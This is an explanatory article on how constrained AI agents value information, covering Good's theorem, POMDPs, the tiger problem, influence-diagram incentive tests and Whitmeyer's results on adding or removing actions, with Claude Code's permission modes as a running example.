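# How AI agents with limited power to act seek and use information

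## What is instrumental information-seeking, and how can an agent's actions be constrained?

Instrumental information-seeking means gathering information because it can improve a later choice. For example, suppose a company lets a software assistant open any document, log or program in its files, but requires an employee to approve each change before the assistant makes it. When an employee asks the assistant to fix an error in last night's sales report, it opens the error log first, because the log can help it decide which fix to propose.

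Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, works much like this in its Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files without asking but stops for the user's consent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The textbook theory of the value of information assumes a decision maker who can carry out whichever choice looks best given the information. An assistant like this one can read files more freely than it can act, and it is not obvious whether having less power to act gives it less reason to seek information.

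### What a signal is worth

In decision theory, the state θ is the unknown fact that matters to the assistant, here whether the fault lies in the program that adds up the sales or in the data it reads. The belief μ assigns a probability to each possible state. The action set A contains the actions the assistant can take when it chooses, and the payoff u(a, θ) measures how well action a turns out in state θ. A signal is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. The error log is a signal because some entries are more likely when the program is at fault than when the data are.

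An agent that has to choose at once does best with the action whose expected payoff is highest under its current belief. The value function records how well that is:

V(μ) = max over a in A of Σ_θ μ(θ) u(a, θ)

If the agent sees a signal s first, it revises μ to a new belief μ_s by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, and then picks the best action for the new belief. It cannot tell beforehand which signal will come, so the worth of looking is an average over the possible signals:

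value of information = E_s[V(μ_s)] − V(μ)

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines the value of a signal as this difference. The value of a free signal is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the signal and act as it would have without it. Decision analysts sometimes use the buying price instead, which is the most an agent should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the expected-utility measure to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and the buying price to Howard in 1967. The two measures are equal when payoffs are in money and the agent is indifferent to risk.

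The smallest useful case has two states and two actions. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in the program or the data, and the assistant proposes one of two repairs, worth 1 if it fits the fault and 0 if it does not. A guess earns 1/2 on average. Now suppose the log indicates the true source of the fault with probability q, where q is more than 1/2. Whichever source the log indicates, the assistant now assigns it probability q, so the matching repair has an expected value of q. The log is therefore worth q − 1/2. A log that is right four times in five is worth 0.3, and a perfect one is worth 1/2.

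The log is worth less when the assistant already has an opinion. If the assistant already gives the program a probability r above 1/2, it can earn r without looking at the log. If it looks, it can follow the log and earn q, or ignore it and earn r. So the log is worth q − r when q exceeds r. Otherwise it is worth nothing, because it is too weak to change the assistant's opinion.

Looking also has drawbacks in most real settings. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) includes interruption and waiting among them when a language-model agent stops to question its user, and traces the problem of whether information is worth getting before acting back to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. If looking carries a penalty κ, the assistant in the example should look only if q − r is greater than κ. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that adapt to individual users, proves the same rule in terms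 of errors, which is to ask only when the chance of error in deciding now exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The two inequalities match when the first chance of error is 1 − r and the second is 1 − q. The proof requires answers that are equally unreliable in both directions, which is a strong assumption about real users.

### Information that is real and worthless

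Suppose the log is right three times in four, and a second, independent log is equally reliable. The first log is worth 1/4. If the assistant opens both, they agree with probability 5/8, and it is then right nine times in ten. They disagree with probability 3/8, and it is then right half the time. Its expected payoff is 5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as with one log, so the second log is worth nothing. Liang sets this case as an exercise.

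Yet the assistant did learn something from it. Information gain, the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty, is measured in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The first log yields about 0.19 bits and the second another 0.14. But no entry in the second log makes the other repair strictly better, so the extra 0.14 bits are not usable information, meaning information that could change what the agent does or what others do on its advice.

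*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test of language-model agents around this point. An agent helps a person make a decision but lacks some facts that only the person knows. An optimisation program computes how far each missing fact can change the best decision, so a question's value does not depend on anyone's opinion. A good agent asks only about the few facts that matter.

The value of a question also depends on the stakes, which bits don't measure. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the formulas above to a language model that must either ask a user another question or commit to an action. In one of their guessing games, correctly identifying an animal scores 1, and in another, a correct medical diagnosis scores 10. A question that raises the chance of a right answer by the same amount in both games is worth ten times as much in the medical one, however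 many bits it yields. The model has to supply the probabilities, so the calculated value is only as accurate as the model's estimates. Dong and colleagues prompt it for a distribution over what the user might want, have it simulate the user's possible answers to each candidate question, and prompt it again for the revised distribution.

Instrumental seeking differs from an inquiry drive, which is a goal or reward that makes an agent value information whether or not it can use it. An assistant rewarded only for a correct repair has no reason to open the second log, and has a reason not to if opening it takes any effort. If the assistant also gets a small reward for every bit of information it gains (an extra term in the reward function in formal models), it will open the second log, and perhaps a third, even after the choice of repair is settled.

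An observer should not quickly infer such a drive from one seemingly unnecessary check, though. Reading the second log might help the assistant prevent next month's fault, in which case it is instrumental to a later choice than the one the observer had in mind.

### Epistemic actions

Opening a log is an epistemic action, meaning an action taken to improve the evidence for a later choice. It is useful only for informing that choice and does not itself repair the report. The term comes from *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994). The paper contrasts epistemic actions with pragmatic actions, which bring the agent physically closer to its goal.

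Their evidence came from Tetris, the video game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fill rows. If players turned a piece only to place it, a piece with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average. Kirsh and Maglio recorded more turns than placement required. Players made some of them while the piece was still entering the screen, before they could have chosen where to put it. Turning a piece then exposes its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players were most likely to do this when the visible part left both the shape and its column ambiguous, which is when a turn gives the most information. Trying to get the piece into position early would not produce that pattern. In a follow-up, *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh found that players later undid a larger share of their moves as they got better at the game.

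Kirsh and Maglio argued that models of planning have to track what the player knows as well as the physical state of the game. A player who slides a piece to the left and back again leaves the game unchanged but may have learned something, and a model that tracks only the physical state would count both moves as wasted. In the notation above, the description of the situation must include μ as well as θ. Kirsh and Maglio also conceded that one action can both advance the game and inform the player, since turning a piece towards its final orientation may also help the player recognise it. "Epistemic" therefore describes an action's purpose, which can't be identified from the movement alone.

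Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply the idea to agents built on language models and distinguish three modes. An agent can acquire evidence that it lacks, as when the assistant opens another log or asks the employee which figure looked wrong. It can transform evidence that it already holds into a more useful form. For example, splitting a national sales total by shop can reveal that the program counted one shop twice. Or it can probe, which means acting on a system to produce evidence that did not exist before. The assistant might run the program on a tiny file whose correct total it knows. In Liu and colleagues' example from ScienceWorld, a simulated environment, an agent builds a circuit with an unknown material to find out whether it conducts electricity. They warn that probing people or other agents can alter the behaviour that the probe was meant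 to reveal.

Under the formula for V(μ), transforming data is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner, which has already drawn every conclusion the data support. But a person or a language model can miss what the data imply, so rearranging them may change the choice. Liu and colleagues therefore define the value of an epistemic action relative to the agent that takes it. They use the familiar selection rule, in which the agent estimates the expected value of its later decision after each available epistemic action, subtracts the action's cost, and commits at once if no action beats committing. They stress that an agent can use this rule to rank the epistemic actions it has, but not to gain one that its designers left out. An agent equipped only to search cannot run an experiment, however well it estimates what the experiment would be worth.

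Epistemic actions do not enlarge an agent's powers either. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a safety test for language-model agents, hides certain facts from the agent's ordinary tools and offers a separate tool that returns them on request. By design, a successful request changes what the agent can observe but not what it is permitted to do.

### Kinds of constraint

An agent is constrained if it has fewer actions available, needs approval to act, can act only late, has a limited budget, or cannot run certain experiments. These restrictions change different parts of the model and affect the formulas differently.

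The simplest way to constrain an agent is to remove actions from A, the set of actions it can take. Users of Claude Code can write deny rules that block particular tools, and according to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. A company could use such a rule to keep its assistant from deleting files.

Approval leaves A unchanged but lets someone block the agent's choice before it takes effect. In the simplest model, the choice goes through with probability p, the implementation probability, and otherwise a fixed default takes its place, such as leaving the files alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39% of its plans, which would make p about 0.97 for a single command and 0.61 for a plan. Those are averages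 over many users and tasks, and a fixed default leaves out that a user who rejects a plan may well ask for another. The approver can also be an automated check, such as the one Anthropic made the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026, which blocks actions it classes as risky.

One constraint is a delay before the agent's choice takes effect. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has them return finished code changes for engineers to review by morning. By then, what the agents investigated may have changed.

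A budget limits how much money, time or user patience an agent may use up. Dong and colleagues built an agent that can ask a maximum number of questions and incurs a penalty for each one. It stops early when no remaining question is worth the penalty.

Restrictions on experiments limit the epistemic actions themselves. Liu and colleagues give an example for each of their modes: an agent that sees only static screenshots is limited in what it can acquire, an irreversible summary hinders transforming and checking the evidence, and a simulator without adjustable variables rules out probing. A rule meant to prevent unwanted changes can also restrict experiments by accident. In Manual mode, Claude Code generally has to ask before it runs a command, so the assistant needs consent to try the sales program on a test file, just as it does to repair the program.

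Finally, designers can limit an agent's output to answers. In the flight task that Dong and colleagues use, the agent sees a user's choices from five earlier rounds, may ask questions, and then predicts which of three new flights the user will prefer, but it doesn't book anything. Information can still be quite valuable to such an agent, but its value depends entirely on what someone else does with the answer.

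Most working systems combine several of these. In plan mode, for example, Claude Code reads a body of code and drafts a plan, but it cannot edit anything until the user approves the plan. Until then, it is an agent limited to answers. It can read almost anything, but it has very little scope to experiment unless the automated check is available to clear its commands.

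## How do the standard models decide when information is worth getting?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent that maximises its expected payoff never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. An intuitive reason is that the agent can always ignore the information. The proof also shows when the agent gains and what has to be true for it not to lose.

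Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's note to a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer ten years earlier. Suppose a bettor knows that the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and could take into account much more about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, the horse's chance of winning given the jockey alone is as correct as its chance given all the evidence, because each correctly reflects the evidence it is based on. Ayer asked why the bettor should then prefer the chance based on more evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to make better choices with it. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had reached related results before Good, Ramsey in an unpublished note from the 1920s.

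### Good's argument

The proof compares two ways of making the same decision. U(a | s) is the expected payoff of action a after signal s, calculated with the revised belief μ_s.

An agent that decides now picks one action and takes it whatever the signal would have been. Its present belief is the average of the beliefs it might hold after looking, so the present expected payoff of an action is an average too. The agent picks the action with the highest average:

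deciding now = max over a in A of Σ_s P(s) U(a | s)

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each signal:

looking first = Σ_s P(s) [max over a in A of U(a | s)]

The two expressions differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after averaging. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 1996) explains the inequality with a table that has a row for each action and a column for each signal. Each cell holds the action's payoff weighted by the signal's probability. Deciding now means choosing one row and adding up its cells, whereas looking first means adding up the highest cell in every column. The second total can't be smaller than the first, and it is larger unless one row has the highest cell in every column, meaning that one action is best whatever the signal.

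In the example of the assistant with the faulty sales report, the log is right four times in five. Each repair's row contains 0.4 under the signal that favours it and 0.1 under the other, which add up to 0.5. The largest entries in each column add up to 0.8. The log is worth the difference, 0.3.

Good extended the argument to evidence in an agent's existing records. Consulting a record is also an observation, so it is worth doing whenever the effort is negligible.

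The proof does not depend on how many actions A contains, so an assistant with two permitted repairs has the same guarantee as one with two hundred. If only one action remains, the two expressions are equal. Restricting an agent can therefore change how much a free signal is worth to it, but a restriction that applies whether or not the agent observes the signal gives it no reason to avoid the signal.

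### Where the guarantee fails

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* makes the proof's assumptions explicit. The agent must maximise expected utility, and must be certain that after looking it will update by Bayes' rule and choose well. It must have the same actions available after looking as before. Looking must not change the world in any way that matters to the decision.

Some people don't maximise expected utility, because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory on which this is rational. Her agent values an action by starting from its worst possible payoff and adding each successive improvement, weighted by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility, but if r(x) = x², unlikely improvements count for much less.

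Campbell-Moore and Salow's *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019) uses this second rule to construct a case in which an agent avoids free information. She holds one of a hundred lottery tickets and values each extra dollar equally. A safe lottery pays $1,000 on every ticket. A risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. She values the risky lottery at 0.99² × $1,000 + 0.10² × $1,000 = $990.10, so she prefers the safe one.

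She can now find out, for free, whether her ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky lottery is worth (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, and she switches to it. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing the risky lottery, which she currently values at less than the safe one, so she would pay up to $9.90 not to find out.

*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak, 2010) explains such cases by the risk of misleading evidence. Evidence is misleading here if it leads an agent to an action that turns out worse than the one it would otherwise have taken. In this case, that happens if she holds ticket 1. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance of a better choice always makes up for this risk, but it may not for an agent that weighs bad outcomes more heavily.

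The example also depends on her making her choice after she learns more. If she could commit to the safe lottery beforehand, the information would not harm her, as Campbell-Moore and Salow acknowledge. Philosophers who think it irrational to refuse free evidence can treat the case as an objection to Buchak's theory. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, which a single probability cannot represent.

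In an example that Skyrms takes from an Abbott and Costello film, getting information changes the action set. Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it. This gives him the information but uses up the match. The assistant would similarly lose the chance to change the sales program if the deadline passed while it was reading logs.

Getting information can also have side effects. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes the suspense. If she reads a plot summary first, she can still choose either book, but the summary spoils the novel, so she now prefers the biography. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, point out another side effect. An adversary who learns that an agent has more information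 may behave more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off.

Schwarz gives a stranger case, in which looking has no side effect. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she foresaw that a man would look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she foresaw that he wouldn't. He thinks the two equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box and expects $1. If he looks, he becomes confident that the money is in the black box and takes that, but by his estimate before looking, the black box is worth only $0.50. So he does better not to look, even though the weather doesn't affect the payoff. This calculation assumes causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about.

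Despite these counterexamples, the theorem still holds for ordinary cases like the sales log, where opening a file changes nothing. The counterexamples matter more for an agent whose overseers watch what it reads and adjust its permissions in response, because reading a file can then change what the agent is allowed to do.

### Planning over beliefs

Good's agent makes one observation and then acts once. Most agents alternate between observing and acting, and many of their actions both change the world and reveal something about it. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

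*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The reward function gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state. The observation function gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the resulting state.

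The agent never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief μ, and after each action and observation it revises μ by Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues show that this belief summarises everything in the agent's history that bears on the current state. A planner can therefore treat the belief as if it were the state and work backwards from the end. With t steps left, the value function is

V_t(μ) = max over a in A of [ R(μ, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | μ, a) V_{t−1}(μ_{a,o}) ]

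Here R(μ, a) is the expected immediate reward, μ_{a,o} is the belief after taking action a and observing o, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This is the kind of planning model Kirsh and Maglio called for, one that tracks what the player knows as well as where the pieces are.

The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. The model has no separate class of information-gathering actions, because in general every action affects both the world and what the agent knows. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot in an office building loses time when it stops to ask for directions, and it learns that a corridor is a dead end when it crashes into the wall.

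The value of information comes from the shape of V. A complete plan states what to do now and what to do after each possible observation. Its expected payoff is a straight-line function of the belief, and V is the upper edge of all these lines. With two possible states, V is therefore bowl-shaped, low in the middle where the agent is unsure and higher towards the ends where it is nearly certain. An observation can move the belief towards either end, but the average of the possible new beliefs equals the current one, so on average V rises or stays the same. The planner gives up immediate reward for an observation when the expected rise in later value, after discounting, is larger than the reward given up.

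Restricting an agent's plans can therefore remove all the value of an observation or leave it unchanged. If only one plan remains, V is a single straight line, so an observation can't raise its average. If the restriction removes only plans that are nowhere better than the others, V stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues discard such plans to save computation.

Computation is the main practical difficulty. In the simplest exact method, the number of candidate plans at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. Real agents have to approximate, so an agent may miscalculate and fail to look even when it has good reason to.

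A POMDP also assumes that the agent has a correct model of how its actions and observations work. The Bayes-adaptive version drops this assumption and treats the unknown features of the model as part of the hidden state, so the agent's belief covers both its situation and the rules that govern it. The agent then plans as before, and it experiments only because what it learns about the rules can improve its later choices.

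Suppose the assistant has an old repair script that works six times in ten, and a new one that either always works or never does, with equal probability. For a single repair it should use the old script, which has 0.6 expected successes compared with 0.5 for the new one. For two repairs, it should try the new script first. If the script works, the assistant can use it again with certainty, and if it fails, the assistant can go back to the old one. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3, compared with 1.2 from using the old script twice. Now suppose the company allows only one use of the new script. The assistant would learn just as much from trying it, but couldn't use it again if it worked. The expected total would fall to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the assistant should use the old script for both repairs.

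### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate POMDPs with a game in which an agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the treasure door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. To simplify the arithmetic, the version here also lets the agent leave for a reward of 0, which the original game does not.

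If the agent believes with probability x that the treasure is behind a certain door, opening that door is worth 10x − 100(1 − x). This is positive only when x is above 10/11, or about 91%. One listen raises x only to 85%, which makes opening the door worth −6.5. So after one listen the agent still leaves, with a reward 1 lower than if it had not listened.

If the agent instead listens twice, the two results agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the agent is then about 97% sure which door is better. Opening that door adds 0.85² × 10 − 0.15² × 100 = 4.975 to the expected payoff. If the results disagree, the agent is back at even odds and leaves. After subtracting 2 for listening, the plan is worth about +2.98.

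Neither listen is worth anything alone, but together they are worth almost 5 before their cost, whereas in the earlier example the second log added nothing to the first. An agent that considered only one listen at a time would turn down a profitable game, which is one reason to plan several steps ahead.

Now lock one of the doors. The listens are as accurate as before, but the agent can use their agreement only when it favours the door that still opens, which is half the time. The gain halves to about 2.49, and two listens committed in advance are worth only +0.49. If both doors are locked, the agent leaves whatever it hears and the two listens are worth −2. In all three cases they yield the same 0.6 bits of information about the tiger. (Taking away the option to leave has the opposite effect and makes listening more valuable.)

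Committing to exactly two listens is wasteful. With both doors usable and no time limit, the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger three more times on one side than the other, which is worth about 5.16. With one usable door, the agent should leave as soon as the tiger seems more likely to be behind that door, and open it once it has heard the tiger three more times on the other side. This plan is worth about 1.55. With no usable door, a planner never listens and gets 0. An agent gets the −2 if it still follows the two-listen plan, which was made for a game in which it could act.

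In the original game, a new round starts each time the agent opens a door, so extra listening also postpones the next treasure. Kaelbling and colleagues find that, when later rewards are discounted, the agent should stop listening once one side leads by two observations. When they reduce the accuracy of listening to 65%, it needs a lead of five. Less reliable evidence can therefore lead an agent to gather more of it, so a large number of checks is not necessarily a sign of curiosity.

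### A test that needs no numbers

The calculations so far require probabilities and payoffs, which an outside observer rarely knows. An influence diagram leaves out these numbers. It has a node for each uncertain fact, a node for the decision, and one or more nodes for payoffs. In the causal version, arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes that fact before choosing.

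*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to work out which facts an AI system could benefit from knowing. To test a fact X, the paper adds an arrow from X to the decision. X can't be downstream of the decision, because the arrow would then close a loop. The system could benefit from knowing X if, given the decision and everything else the system observes, information can still flow from X to a payoff that the decision can affect.

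Information can flow along a path in either direction, but some nodes block it. If the path runs straight through a node or forks outwards from it, the node blocks the path when its value is taken as given. If two arrows on the path meet head to head at a node, the node blocks the path unless its value, or the value of something it affects, is given. Two unrelated causes therefore become informative about each other once someone knows their common effect. For example, if a fire or burnt toast can set off an alarm, finding burnt toast makes a fire less likely, but only for someone who has heard the alarm.

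If every path is blocked, X is worth nothing to the agent, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Earlier researchers had proved this. Everitt and colleagues proved the converse for problems with a single decision, which is that if some path is open, X has positive value for some probabilities and payoffs. They had to construct a problem in which the best choice changes with the value of X, because the payoff can depend statistically on X even when the same choice is always best.

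One example is a model that predicts university students' grades. In the hypothetical population, the school a student attended affects the quality of their education, and gender has no relevant effect. The model could therefore benefit from knowing a student's school but not their gender.

In the sales-report example, the fault affects both the log and the accuracy of the final report. A path runs from the log back to the fault and on to the report, so the log passes the test. If the assistant already knows the fault, that knowledge blocks the path and the log fails. A second log passes even when the assistant has read the first, although it was worth nothing with the numbers used earlier. Passing the test shows only that a fact could be valuable, and its actual value has to be calculated from the numbers.

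Suppose the company lets the assistant read everything but ignores its proposals. The arrow from the assistant's decision to the report disappears. The log still predicts whether the report will be right, but the test leaves the report out because the decision can no longer affect it. If the decision can't affect any other payoff either, the test finds no path and every observation is worth zero. The formula for V also gives zero, because when the payoff doesn't depend on the action, the average expected payoff after looking equals the expected payoff before.

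The test is whether any action can affect the payoff. An assistant with a thousand actions gains nothing from the log if none of them affects the report. An assistant that can only make a recommendation can still gain a lot if an employee follows it, because the employee is then part of a path from the decision to the report. The test cannot detect less drastic restrictions. If the company cuts the assistant's options from ten repairs to two, or carries out its choice only half the time, the arrow from the decision to the report is still there.

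Poh and Horvitz also use these diagrams to show that if fact Y bears on the payoff only through fact X, and the decision affects neither, then perfect knowledge of X is worth at least as much as perfect knowledge of Y. Knowing the fault itself is therefore worth at least as much as reading any log of it. Their proof holds for any list of actions, so removing actions may reduce both values to zero but can't make Y worth more than X.

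Everitt and colleagues prove their test for one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues report an equally complete version for a single agent that makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it has seen. Related tests identify which variables an agent would benefit from controlling.

### What a constraint changes in each model

| Model | What it holds fixed | What a constraint changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
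| Good's theorem | The actions and their payoffs, whether or not the agent looks | The size of the gain from a free signal, which may rise or fall but not below zero. If looking itself brings on the constraint, the guarantee no longer holds. |
| POMDP | The actions, the rewards, and a correct model of transitions and observations | The plans available, and so the shape of V. Approval and delay alter what an action leads to, a budget becomes part of the state, and a ban on experiments removes possible observations. |
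| Bayes-adaptive planning | The actions, the rewards, and the initial belief about how the world works | How much the agent can find out about the rules, and how many later choices can benefit from it |
| Influence diagram | The arrows between facts, decision and payoffs | The result of the test, but only if the constraint removes an arrow. If no path leads from the decision to a payoff, every observation is worth zero. |

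## Does taking away actions make information worth less?

Taking away an action can make a piece of information worth less or more to an agent. Removing an action can't raise the agent's expected payoff, with or without the information, but it may lower one payoff more than the other. If the payoff without the information falls more, the information becomes more valuable. A general theorem shows that removing an action can almost never make every piece of information more valuable.

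Suppose the assistant with the faulty sales report has three options. Action L repairs the program, and has utility 1 if the program is at fault (state 1) and 0 if the data are (state 2). Action R repairs the data, and has utility 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. Action S withdraws the report and reissues last week's figures with a warning, and has utility 0.8 in either state. Let x be the assistant's probability that the program is at fault.

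At even odds, an uninformed assistant does best with S and gets 0.8. If it knew the fault, it would make the right repair and get 1, so perfect information is worth 0.2. If the company forbids S, the assistant is left with the original choice between two repairs, where a guess gets 0.5 and perfect information is worth another 0.5. If finding out the fault lowers the payoff by 0.3, only the constrained assistant investigates. It ends up with 0.7, less than the 0.8 it could have had from S.

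The same ban has the opposite effect when x = 0.2 and the assistant can see a weak signal that moves x to 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability. If S is allowed, the assistant chooses R (worth 0.9) when x falls to 0.1 and S (worth 0.8) when x rises to 0.3. The average is 0.85, compared with 0.8 without the signal, so the signal is worth 0.05. If S is forbidden, the assistant chooses R whatever it sees, so the signal is worth nothing.

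Removing R instead makes perfect information less valuable at even odds. The uninformed assistant still gets 0.8 from S. The informed one gets 1 if the program is at fault but only 0.8 if the data are, for an average of 0.9.

| Actions allowed | Payoff at even odds, uninformed | Payoff at even odds, fully informed | Value of perfect information | Value of the weak signal at x = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
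| L, R, S | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| L, R | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| L, S | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

### Where the agent is undecided

The two effects of banning S have the same explanation. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define an agent's confidence set as the beliefs at which every action that is best now would still be best. They prove that a signal has positive value exactly when it has some chance of moving the agent's belief out of this set.

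With all three actions and even odds, the confidence set runs from x = 0.2 to x = 0.8, because S is best throughout that range. A signal that moves x up or down by 0.1 is therefore worth nothing. Without S, the two repairs tie at even odds, and the confidence set shrinks to the single belief x = 0.5. The same signal is now worth 0.1, because any evidence breaks the tie.

Weak signals are worth most to an agent that is undecided between two actions. The assistant is undecided at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 when S is allowed, but at even odds (x = 0.5) when S is forbidden. The ban therefore makes weak signals more valuable at x = 0.5 and less valuable at x = 0.2.

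De Lara and Gossner also consider agents that can adjust their actions by degrees. In their insurance example, a small piece of news about risk is worthless to someone far from buying insurance, because it won't change her decision. It is worth most to someone on the verge of buying. Someone already insured can use the news to adjust her coverage, but the gain is very small, roughly proportional to the square of the change in belief.

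A rule that replaces graded choices with a few fixed ones can therefore also raise or lower the value of information. Suppose the assistant has to report a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a payoff of 1 − (a − θ)², where θ is 1 if the program is at fault and 0 if it isn't. Its best report is x, the probability it assigns to the program being at fault, and a signal that moves x up or down by 0.1 is worth 0.01 whether x starts at 0.3 or 0.5. If the company allows only 0 or 1, the same signal is worth 0.1 at x = 0.5 and nothing at x = 0.3.

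### When all information becomes more valuable

*Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer 2026, first circulated in 2022) sets a stricter standard. A change to an agent's decision problem counts as making information more valuable only if every signal is worth at least as much as before, whatever the agent initially believed.

Let V_old and V_new be the agent's value functions before and after the change, and let D = V_new − V_old. The requirement is

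E_s[V_new(μ_s)] − V_new(μ) ≥ E_s[V_old(μ_s)] − V_old(μ)

which rearranges to

E_s[D(μ_s)] ≥ D(μ)

This holds for every signal and every starting belief exactly when D is convex, meaning that the average of D at any two beliefs is never below its value at the average of those beliefs. Whitmeyer calls this theorem a modest contribution, and *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) traces a version of it back to 1984. Whitmeyer adds an account of which changes make D convex.

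The ban on S does not. D is 0 up to x = 0.2, falls to −0.3 at x = 0.5, and rises back to 0 at x = 0.8. The curve bends upwards at 0.5, where the ban makes information more valuable, but downwards at 0.2 and 0.8.

Whitmeyer gives a test for a single added action that doesn't require calculating D. Each old action has a region, made up of the beliefs at which it is the best of the old actions. A new action is refining if it is strictly best at some beliefs and the beliefs at which it is at least as good as every old action all lie inside a single old action's region. Adding a useful action makes information more valuable, in the demanding sense, exactly when the action is refining.

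His example is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a broken bone that is still in place, or a displaced fracture. At first the doctor can only put on a cast or do nothing. Then the insurer agrees to cover surgery, which is best only if she is confident that the fracture is displaced. Without surgery, she would have used a cast in those cases, so surgery is refining. She still needs all the distinctions she needed before, and now also has a reason to tell a displaced fracture from a break that is still in place.

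Suppose the insurer covers stretching exercises instead, which are better than rest for a fracture but worse than rest for a sprain. A doctor who is unsure whether the hand is broken will now prescribe exercises in some cases where she would have chosen a cast and in others where she would have chosen rest. Without exercises, a doctor undecided between a cast and rest benefited from even weak evidence, because it could settle her choice. With exercises available, weak evidence no longer changes what she does.

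In the sales example, R is refining when the assistant starts with L and S, because R becomes the best action only at beliefs where S was best. S is not refining when the assistant starts with L and R, because it becomes the best action at some beliefs where L was best and at others where R was best.

De Lara questions a step in the proof of this test. His own version needs the extra condition that the new action is never better than the old action it partly replaces, except where it is also better than all the others. He does not see how this follows from refinement, but it does. Suppose the new action were better than the old one at some belief outside the old one's region. Then it would be better all along the straight line from any belief it takes over to that outside belief. Where the line crossed the edge of the old region, the new action would be strictly best, and it would stay best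 for some distance beyond the edge. But a refining action is never best outside the old region.

If several actions are added at once and each is refining by itself, together they make information more valuable. Actions that are not refining by themselves can sometimes do so too, but only if their payoffs are finely balanced. For example, the company could start with L and R and add two stronger repairs, each of which pays 2 when it fits the fault. With only L and R, a signal that moves x by 0.1 from even odds is worth 0.1. If the company adds only the stronger program repair, the signal is worth nothing, because that repair is best whether x is 0.4 or 0.6. If it adds both stronger repairs, the signal is worth 0.2. But if one of the two pays 2.1 instead of 2, a signal that moves x by only 0.01 from even odds is worth nothing, although it was worth 0.01 with only L and R.

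Making both repairs stronger amounts to doubling the stakes. Whitmeyer proves that multiplying all payoffs by a number above 1 makes all information more valuable, and multiplying them by a number below 1 makes it less valuable.

Information can become more valuable without the agent gathering more of it. If D is convex, an agent that chooses how much to learn will not choose strictly less information than before, for a broad family of cost functions. With only two states it will learn at least as much, but with three or more it may learn about something else instead, and neither choice need be more informative than the other. In Whitmeyer's example where D isn't convex, two new actions make every signal more valuable at one starting belief, yet an agent with that belief chooses to learn less. The new actions have high expected payoffs when the agent is moderately confident, so it stops investigating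 sooner.

### Why removals fail the test

Whitmeyer proves in Proposition 4.7 that, for any agent with finitely many actions, a consequential removal of actions with leftovers can't make information more valuable in his demanding sense. A removal is consequential if it lowers the agent's value function at some belief. It has leftovers if at least one remaining action was strictly best at some belief before the removal.

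The proof constructs a signal that the ban makes less valuable. It starts at a belief where an action that is still allowed is strictly best, so the ban doesn't change the agent's payoff from choosing immediately. The signal usually moves the belief a little further into the region where that action is best, but occasionally moves it to a point where the forbidden action was best. Because the ban lowers only the expected payoff from choosing after the signal, the signal is worth less.

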